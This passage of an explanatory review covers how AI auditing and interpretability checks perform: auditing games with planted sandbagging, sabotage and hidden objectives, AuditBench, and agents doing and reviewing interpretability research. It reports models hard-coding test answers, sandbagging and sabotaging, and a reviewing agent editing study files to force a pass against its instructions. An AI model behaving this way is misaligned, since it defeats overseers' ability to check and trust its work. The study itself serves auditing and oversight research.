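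The same project found a sparse-autoencoder feature that fires where the model exploits a flaw, for example on unnecessary decimals and film recommendations. In the original Llama, this feature fires mostly on technical text, such as chemistry. The researchers already knew the objective when they looked, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

Taylor and colleagues' game also measured false alarms. Two of the five models sandbagged. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors flagged all three harmless models and one of the sandbaggers, and cleared the other sandbagger. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin flips.

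An audit at Anthropic went much better, probably because nobody had trained the models to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the company's model Claude to sabotage its work, for example by deleting files. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, scored them and summarized the results. Within two hours, a human auditor using this material identified all three saboteurs and judged both harmless models more likely harmless than not.

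The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. For the other two, individual transcripts contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent, but they went unnoticed among thousands of others. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. So a checker can sometimes correct a report that found nothing by reading the evidence the producer collected, without repeating the search. This takes a few hours, but it can't reveal a behaviour that none of the test conversations triggered.

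### Audits by AI agents

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers can run an AI agent on the same game many times, starting afresh each time, and measure how often it succeeds. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated Marks and colleagues' model using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. In the others, it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were essential to these successes. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be unrepresentative.

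Another agent looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. A third agent received a description of the behaviour and only had to build a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but knowing what to test for plausibly explains much of the gap between 13% and 88%.

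AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and their team, covers more cases. It contains 56 models with 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, each planted in two ways and concealed in two ways. An agent running on a small Claude model investigates one model at a time and submits ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any guess is right.

| Audit | Planted cases found | Harmless models flagged |
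| --- | --- | --- |
| Four human teams, reward-model objective | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| One agent, same objective | 13% of runs | Not measured |
| Many agents combined, same objective | 42% of runs | Not measured |
| AuditBench, agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| AuditBench, agent with the best added tool | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| AuditBench, hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% of runs | Not measured |
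| Sandbagging game, first 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Overt saboteurs, human auditor with agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |

The best tool in AuditBench has a second model write many text openings, which the audited model then continues. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but on one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. On the hardest type of model, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

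Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that verifying whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right hypothesis is hard. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder returned features about input and output formats in programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coding.

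Their conclusion supports the premise only for claims of presence. Somebody who claims that a behaviour is present gives the checker a hypothesis to test, but to check a claim that nothing is there, the checker has to think of every hypothesis. The checker may not even know which searches the producer ran. In two thirds of the runs where AuditBench agents had a tool that makes the model continue plain text, they never used it, and a checker who saw only a report of "nothing found" would not know that.

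Even when a behaviour has been planted in a model, the model may not reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models, with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as a control. Only seven showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may therefore have missed less than it seems. The paper's own method, which trains only a few parameters, worked on all seven, but with so few models its true miss rate could still be as high as 35% (at 95% confidence).

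### What a clean audit is worth

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches a share *c* of hidden objectives, the probability that a model with a clean result has one anyway is

`0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9)`

If the audit catches 75% of cases, the chance that a cleared model is harmful is 0.025 / 0.925, or about 2.7%. If it catches 25%, the chance is 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%, not much below the checker's initial 10%. False alarms would weaken a clean result further, because a smaller share of the cleared models would be harmless.

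To bring the probability down to 0.1%, the audit would have to catch about 99.1% of hidden objectives. By the 3/*n* rule, establishing that rate takes about 330 planted cases with no misses. Anthropic caught three saboteurs out of three, which is compatible with a catch rate as low as 37%.

These catch rates also come only from planted cases. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a specific behaviour into a model changes a small, interpretable part of its representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. But Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training may produce sandbagging that is harder to detect than the accidental kind. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours that no efficient method will detect. So it isn't clear whether the rates in the table are too high or too low for the objectives that matter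 most.

### What the tools leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations only approximately, and an auditor who reads its features doesn't see the reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activations. Some of this predictable half seems to consist of features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

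In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the other part stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of features active at a time stayed the same. If that continues, larger autoencoders won't remove it. The network also uses this part, or at least performs worse without it. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, this part accounted for its proportional share of the rise in the network's loss. An auditor therefore can't say that the features cover everything, though none of this is evidence of a hidden mechanism.

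*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a model's activations with a reference set of features and trains a new autoencoder on whatever the set leaves out. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, and found features in this remainder that were on average 5 to 22 times as active on text showing the objective as on control text. It is encouraging that the remainder can be searched for planted objectives. But the researchers found the features by comparing transcripts with and without the objective, and an auditor who doesn't know the objective has no such transcripts.

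An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a search among features could lead to a false absence claim. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The test included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, of kinds that were not in the training examples. They compared several detectors:

- A linear probe, which weights the activations directly, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks.
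- A detector based on any single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- A detector based on about 20 features fit those examples but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information. An auditor who found no "harmful intent" feature might have wrongly concluded that the network had no information about harmful intent.

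After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still found them useful for noticing unexpected patterns in a dataset, which is closer to what an audit needs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that task with simpler methods, though they don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Linear probes don't solve the auditor's problem either, because they need labelled training examples, and there are none for an objective nobody has seen.

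### Partial evidence

The usual argument for looking inside a model is that a deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might one day let people systematically block all jailbreaks, which they can now find only by trial and error. That would require a claim that no possible prompt would jailbreak the model.

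Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that it has problems as serious as those of testing behaviour. He asks how researchers who find no deception in a network can know they didn't miss it, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network. He says he can't reason well about what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve, for example by inspecting every feature in detail.

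A reader's comment on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* proposed a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. Somebody who understood 99.9% of the model could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where such a mechanism might be. Another reader replied that, as far as he knew, existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they cover. Another objection was that a reconstruction built from features may carry over things that nobody has understood, for instance in the exact strength of each feature.

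Nanda would still use interpretability alongside other methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps that tempt it to misbehave, because it may catch problems they miss. He told 80,000 Hours that people need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had accordingly stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and now prefers work it can test on current ones.

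As with repeated checks of a label, a portfolio helps only if its methods don't all miss the same things. In the earlier illustration, a model had a 10% chance of having a hidden objective. If four audits each catch half of all hidden objectives and miss independently, a model that passes all four still has about a 0.7% chance of having one. If they all miss the same half, the chance is 5.3%, the same as after a single audit. Researchers can measure the overlap on planted cases, but planted cases may not be typical.

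### Narrower absence claims

A claim that something is absent is easier to check if it specifies the inputs and the mechanism. Some narrow claims can be settled completely, such as that no subset of ten given neurons matters on a given input, or that a circuit and its network agree throughout a small region around an image. Random samples and the 3/*n* rule are enough to check a claim that a model rarely misbehaves on ordinary prompts.

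Sometimes a checker can avoid having to show that something is absent. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model in the game. The training also improved some harmless models, so using it to detect sandbagging produces false alarms. But an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can do on the test can train it and measure its score without finding out whether it was sandbagging. The demonstration has to come from the same test, because demonstrations from other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal.

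Anthropic's audit supports another narrow claim, that a model is not an overt saboteur. It provides little evidence about a model that hides its sabotage or recognizes when it is being tested, and Treutlein and colleagues name both as cases to study next.

A company that wants to release a model has to support each of its narrow claims about the model and also argue that together they cover every way the model could be dangerous. The second argument is also an absence claim, because it requires that no danger has been left out, and checking the narrow claims one by one can't confirm it.

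## Reviewing interpretability research done by AI agents

An AI agent can now carry out a whole interpretability study, from designing the experiments to writing the report. A reviewer has to check whether the code ran as described and produced the reported numbers. The reviewer also has to check whether those numbers support the interpretation, because an experiment can run correctly and still test the wrong thing.

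### Grading an agent against published circuits

An obvious way to test an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published circuits, including two for the "Mary" task. For each circuit, their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of components and 20 example prompts, and had to work out what each component does. In each round it read the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component.

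OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did fairly well but usually didn't fully agree with the experts. The test is also easier than it sounds, because each circuit has only two to seven groups of components, so a random match would be right between 14% and 50% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues looked into the disagreements and found that some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in the small language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Another study had grouped together 40 heads of a Llama model as heads that fetch the right object when the model has to say what a box contains. Over 500 prompts,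 one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and another 2% of the time. An agent that describes such a head correctly may be marked wrong when its answer is compared with the published one.

Agreement can also mislead, because the model may already know the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the original "Mary" circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Such recall is easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

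Claude could also guess. It did not recognise the circuit that tracks objects in boxes but described a sequence of steps close to the published one. Researchers have described only a few circuits in detail, so a model that knows the field has few possibilities to choose from.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed its results on the "Mary" task with shuffled ones:

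`result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result`

Accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7. An agent working purely from memory would have done equally well at every level, so the experiments did affect the agent's answers. At lower levels, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have recognised the real pattern through the noise. The second explanation is plausible, because a head that always attends to the right name would still stand out over many prompts if the shuffled part landed on a different word each time.

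A much simpler system scored about as well as the agent. The simpler system received a fixed set of results from the same tools, including patching experiments with randomly chosen prompts, and wrote its descriptions in one pass. The agent did more thorough research, but comparing final answers doesn't measure that. For example, the agent tested whether a head that copies names still works when the verb is "talked" instead of "gave", or when companies replace the people.

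### A check that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't depend on human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's predictions. For each pair of heads, the researchers swap the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what they pass on. They define the distance between the two heads as the average change in the network's next-word probabilities.

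They use these distances to score how an agent has grouped the heads. Let *a* be a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* its average distance to the heads of the nearest other group. The head's score is

`s = (b − a) / max(a, b)`

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head behaves more like heads in another group. The table gives the average scores for five of the six circuits.

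| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' published groups scored well above random ones, which suggests that the test measures something real. On every circuit except the one in Pythia-160M, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published groups. But even the published groups scored close to zero on one circuit and no higher than 0.21 on any. Either the published groups are not very distinct or the test is a rough measure. Heads in different layers might do the same job and still not be interchangeable, because they receive their inputs in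 different forms.

The test takes no human time and little computation. The 18 heads analysed in GPT-2 small form 153 pairs, so the test requires 306 swaps on 40 prompts each. However, it checks only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would get the same score as one that got both right. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

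### Agents that skip the experiment

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues studied an agent that observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. They used InterpBench circuits and left out the "Mary" task to reduce the risk of memorisation. They ran the agent on several language models and examined 17 components by hand. With the three strongest models, nearly every hypothesis followed from the agent's observations.

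These agents were better at proposing plausible explanations than at checking them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 93% of the time but designed weaker tests. Better software tools might remove many of the coding errors, but they wouldn't correct flaws in a test's design, such as ignoring half of the hypothesis.

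The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Its description of what the whole circuit computes was correct 77% of the time, the same rate as for the agent that had to test its hypotheses. Someone who read only those descriptions could not tell which ones were based on an experiment.

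Success on built circuits may not carry over to trained ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at describing what the built circuits in InterpBench compute, getting 83% right. But on an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, human raters accepted only one of its ten component descriptions, compared with eight of Claude's. Gemini had often treated activity that only correlates with the answer as evidence that a component produces the answer.

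### Rerunning the whole study

Reviewers can grade the answer, as in these comparisons, but they can also examine the work behind it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a reviewing agent called MechEvalAgent and tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were an AI agent's replications of known findings, ten were an agent's answers to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten were published projects by people.

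MechEvalAgent works through a pass-or-fail checklist. It runs the code and compares the plan, the code and the conclusions. A fresh copy of the model then repeats the experiments without access to the original report, and another agent compares the results. Finally, MechEvalAgent tests the finding on a different model or on new data.

People took an average of 2.2 hours per study to fill in the same checklist: 1 hour for replications, 2.3 hours for open questions and 3.35 hours for human projects. MechEvalAgent typically took less than 30 minutes for a study by an agent and about an hour for one by people.

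Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, but that figure makes the research look worse than it was. The items include whether each block of code runs without error and whether any block repeats another, so a study can fail because of an error that its author fixed in the next block. Bai and colleagues also ran every review three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

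Other failures affected the findings themselves:

- A study of acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from only the first 20 examples. On the full data it was 0.72.
- A replication of the "Mary" circuit concluded that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the baseline. The agent may have been repeating what it remembered from the literature.
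- In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random components.

The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 others. If all of these are real, there were at least 138 failures, of which the people found 63% and the agent 86%. Assuming that the two missed failures independently, we can also estimate the total:

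`87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153`

About 15 failures would then have escaped both. There would be more if people and agents tend to miss the same things.

Some of the 51 may not be real failures. Much of the disagreement was over redundant code. When a study copied the same block for different inputs, MechEvalAgent reported it as redundant and the human reviewers did not. Three people rated the agent's reviews, giving them more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, but all three also co-wrote the paper. Each study went to only one of them, so it isn't known how often two people would have agreed.

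MechEvalAgent and the human reviewers agreed on more than 80% of the checklist items. The agent passed about three quarters of the items, and if the people did too, chance alone would give 62.5% agreement, as with the NeurIPS committees. When the agent had no access to the code, or wasn't allowed to run it, it failed far too many items and agreement fell to about 45%. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because a reviewer who can't run the code has no good way to judge whether it runs.

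### Time to check and time to produce

Bai and colleagues report how long it took to review the 30 studies but not how long it took to produce them, so we can't compare the two directly. People presumably spent weeks or months on their projects, and 3.35 hours of review is a small fraction of that. The agents' studies, however, could take longer to review than to produce. If an agent finished a study every two hours, it would produce 12 a day, while a person working eight hours could review three or four.

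Besides production times, we would need to know how many of the studies reached the right conclusion. If only one study in six is right, the agent in this example takes 12 hours to produce a correct one, and a person takes about 13 hours to review all six and find it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the time needed to produce research and to check it. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes experts days, not much less than the agents' six. The graders could judge the papers well partly because they had already spent months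 researching the same questions. Someone new to the question would probably need longer.

In one of the two papers, the agent was looking for signals inside a model that reveal when its input data has changed. After a few signals failed, it concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the experiments would not have caught the error, because the signals the agent tested did fail. A reviewer would have had to notice that a few failures don't support a claim about all possible signals.

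### Code that runs and conclusions that follow

A study is easier to rerun if it comes with the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and records of the runs. Without the seeds and records, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the code produced the reported number.

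*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified researchers' accounts of how they check code written by AI. In 52.8% of them, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked. Only 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 7.5% mentioned comparing its output with an earlier result.

Newer reviewing agents also focus on whether a paper matches its code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes one that reads and runs the code behind agent-written papers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports that rerunning one paper's code showed that the code did not use the temperature setting stated in the text. The system recorded this mismatch as inconclusive because no predefined rule covered it.

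An experiment can be a poor test even if its code matches the paper. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an early version of MechEvalAgent, Tan (2025) described an agent that "validated" a circuit by checking whether the circuit's components were on the list the agent had been given. That code would run without errors and give the same result every time. A reviewer can catch this mistake by reading the code, but others are harder to see. The intervention experiments on circuits showed that several incompatible explanations can pass the same well-executed test.

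MechEvalAgent's trial on new models and data comes closer to testing the interpretation, but the standard is low. The agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input, and one successful example is enough to pass. If it tried three random texts on the head that attended most to the previous token in 42% of texts, the label "previous-token head" would pass about 80% of the time. The label would usually fail if it had to succeed on most of 100 texts, which would take little extra work for a claim this simple.

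### Who reviews the reviewer

AI reviewers might make interpretability findings easier to check than to produce again, because they replace hours of human work with less than an hour of computation. Kirgis and colleagues saw signs that this might work. Their agents requested an AI review of each draft, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the experts' objections, including Nguyen's. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

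Tan argued that reviewing and trusting the agents had become the bottleneck in 2025, and that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers automate some of the evaluation. His team's solution was an agent called MechEvalAgent, but he said that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent". The later comparison with human reviewers only partly resolves this problem. Those reviewers missed many of the failures the agent found, so high agreement with them doesn't establish that the agent is accurate.

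MechEvalAgent's own behaviour gives reason for caution. In early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also tended to pass items when the checklist was ambiguous. Using the same model to produce and repeat a study adds another risk, since both copies may remember the same published result. MechEvalAgent looks for signs of this, but as the "Mary" experiments showed, a model can know an answer without giving any sign of it. (An agent trained to satisfy such a reviewer could also learn its weaknesses.)

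Researchers could evaluate reviewers without needing an endless chain of further reviewers. They could take sound studies of networks with known circuits, plant errors in some of them, and count how many errors a reviewer misses and how many sound studies it rejects. One evaluation could serve for thousands of reviews. If a reviewer catches all of about 60 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule implies with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 5% of errors of that kind.

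A person can quickly confirm an AI reviewer's objection, such as that a script used only the first 20 examples, just as they can confirm a counterexample to a label. A report of no problems is harder to confirm because it covers the whole study. *From Prose to Properties* warns that passing its own system's checks does not certify a claim. AI reviewers checked much of that system's work, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with one another.

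## What happens when explanations are selected or trained to pass the check

A check's error rate applies to the kind of mistakes it was measured on. If a producer keeps trying until an explanation passes, more mistakes get through. Training that rewards the producer for passing also changes the kind of mistakes it makes.

### The best of fifty attempts

Suppose a check passes 5% of wrong labels, and a producer tries 50 wrong labels for the same feature. If the check errs independently on each, the probability that at least one passes is

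`1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92`

An honest producer can cause this just by discarding labels that fail and trying again. Retrying does the most harm on features for which the producer never finds the right label. Suppose that half of 1,000 features are easy, so that one attempt in five is right, and the other half are so hard that no attempt is. The check passes 90% of right labels.

| Attempts per feature | Features with a label that passed | Of these, right |
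| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 135 | 90 (67%) |
| Up to 50 | 962 | 409 (43%) |

On the easy features, 82% of the labels that pass are right whether the producer makes one attempt per feature or 50. On the 500 hard features, one attempt leaves 475 without a label, but 50 attempts give about 462 a wrong label. A reader who sees only the accepted labels can't tell how many attempts the producer made.

Training also teaches the producer to make the mistakes that the check misses, so the 5% rate no longer holds even for a single attempt. The 2025 proposal for automating interpretability rules out AI judges for this reason. Models can write misleading labels that score well.

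### Explainers trained to describe activations

In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models to describe activations in words, and scored the descriptions in three main ways.

The first check is prediction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used simulation scoring, and some of its trained explainers produced labels that scored higher than the reference labels. These explainers' labels may be more accurate or may just suit the simulator better, and the score doesn't show which.

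The second is question answering. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, then tested them on new tasks, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. This training rewards correct answers to questions that researchers can already answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) trained similar models and found that they confidently gave made-up answers. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction.

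An explainer can also guess a plausible answer from the question without reading the activation, for example when asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian. To prevent this, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to turn the activation into text without seeing the question, and another to answer the question from that text alone.

The third is reconstruction, which needs no questions or known answers. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, one model writes a text about an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual measure is the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

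This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the passages that produced the activations.

### Invented detail

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those summaries matter. It trained one explainer for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The table compares these two explainers with Anthropic's explainer for Claude Opus 4.6.

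| Explainer | Variance explained | Claims judged true of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 28% about names, 24% about details |
| Qwen, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two Qwen explainers reconstruct activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one writes is false. Reconstruction training also reduced the share of the first one's claims that were true, which had been 21%.

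One possible reason is that a few true words are enough for reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an explainer trained only on the part about the last word reached 0.67. Another possible reason is that the false statements vary with the passage in ways the second model learns to decode. Training did quickly remove a sentence about destroying Carthage that the researchers had added to every summary, because an identical sentence used some of the limited space without helping reconstruction. Training therefore removes useless words but keeps false ones that help or do no harm.

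Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four explainers that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the explainers' claims. These percentages could overstate the share of false claims, because a correct statement about what the model was planning could also lack support in the text. One explanation from a Qwen explainer referred to a musician whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. The explanations were still informative, since a judge that saw only the explanation picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

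When Lek and colleagues trained explainers for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own explainers. The studies used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

The score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and always has length 1. A text that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the lowest expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

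`2 − 2‖μ‖`

where *μ* is the average of the activations that fit the text. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the text. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructing model a noisy copy of the activation and asked it to remove the noise with the text's help. If the noisy copy points north-east, the text now rules out north and lowers the error. This kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. They caution that the new score may still reward unsupported wording.

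*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share may be several times higher, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details were probably not in the activation, so the explainer had to invent them.

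Dingeto also trained explainers on artificial data whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the explainer and the second model, which reconstructs the activation from the explanation, developed a private code in which false wording helped the reconstruction. When Dingeto replaced the second model with one trained separately, the false wording lost most of its effect, but true statements kept theirs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of hidden codes when they paraphrased explanations and translated them into French. That test could miss a code like the one Dingeto found, because paraphrasing a false statement preserves its false content.

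Dingeto tried two ways of fixing this by rewarding claims on which the reconstruction depends. The rewarded score rose both times, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The explainer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the score counted.

### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) make a broader argument about selection. They consider AI agents that do alignment research without trying to sabotage it. The agents' results feed into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Producing this estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.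 In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but here a company could release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

They give several reasons why errors in such research may be harder to catch than errors in human research. One is optimisation pressure, since training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. This applies fully to interpretability. For the explainers, for example, an automatic score takes the place of human approval.

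AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see that it is being tested for scheming. Invented details in explanations are a similar kind of mistake. People who quote a sentence have usually read it, so readers tend to take precise detail as a sign of care, but the details were the least reliable part of the explainer for Claude Opus 4.6.

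A third concern is that AI systems may offer arguments that people cannot evaluate. A checker can test labels, circuits and formal proofs without following the producer's reasoning, so this matters less for them than for a whole mechanism described in unfamiliar concepts, or for an argument that a search was thorough enough to rule out hidden objectives.

The last concern is correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an illustration, suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten tests clears every harmless model and half the scheming ones. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the tests clear every model, that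 chance rises to about 9%.

Interpretability has the same problem when one model both writes and scores the labels, as in SAGE. Researchers can use planted cases to measure how often two checks miss the same mistakes, but these cases won't help them find an assumption they don't know they share.

Bowkis and colleagues count measurements of a model's internals among the indirect evidence people must use to judge its safety. It is therefore a fuzzy question how much a probe's accuracy on planted objectives implies about its accuracy on an objective nobody planted, even if the first was measured carefully.

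### When a benchmark decides

Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue the contrary in an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument and reply that, for these problems, a benchmark rather than a fallible person determines whether a fix works.

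Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways of training small open models to behave better, and a separate program scored the results. For each problem, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them. The agents tried more than 150 methods on nine of the ten problems.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many noisy scores is biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. The benchmark they held back doesn't have this bias, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods had no effect. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

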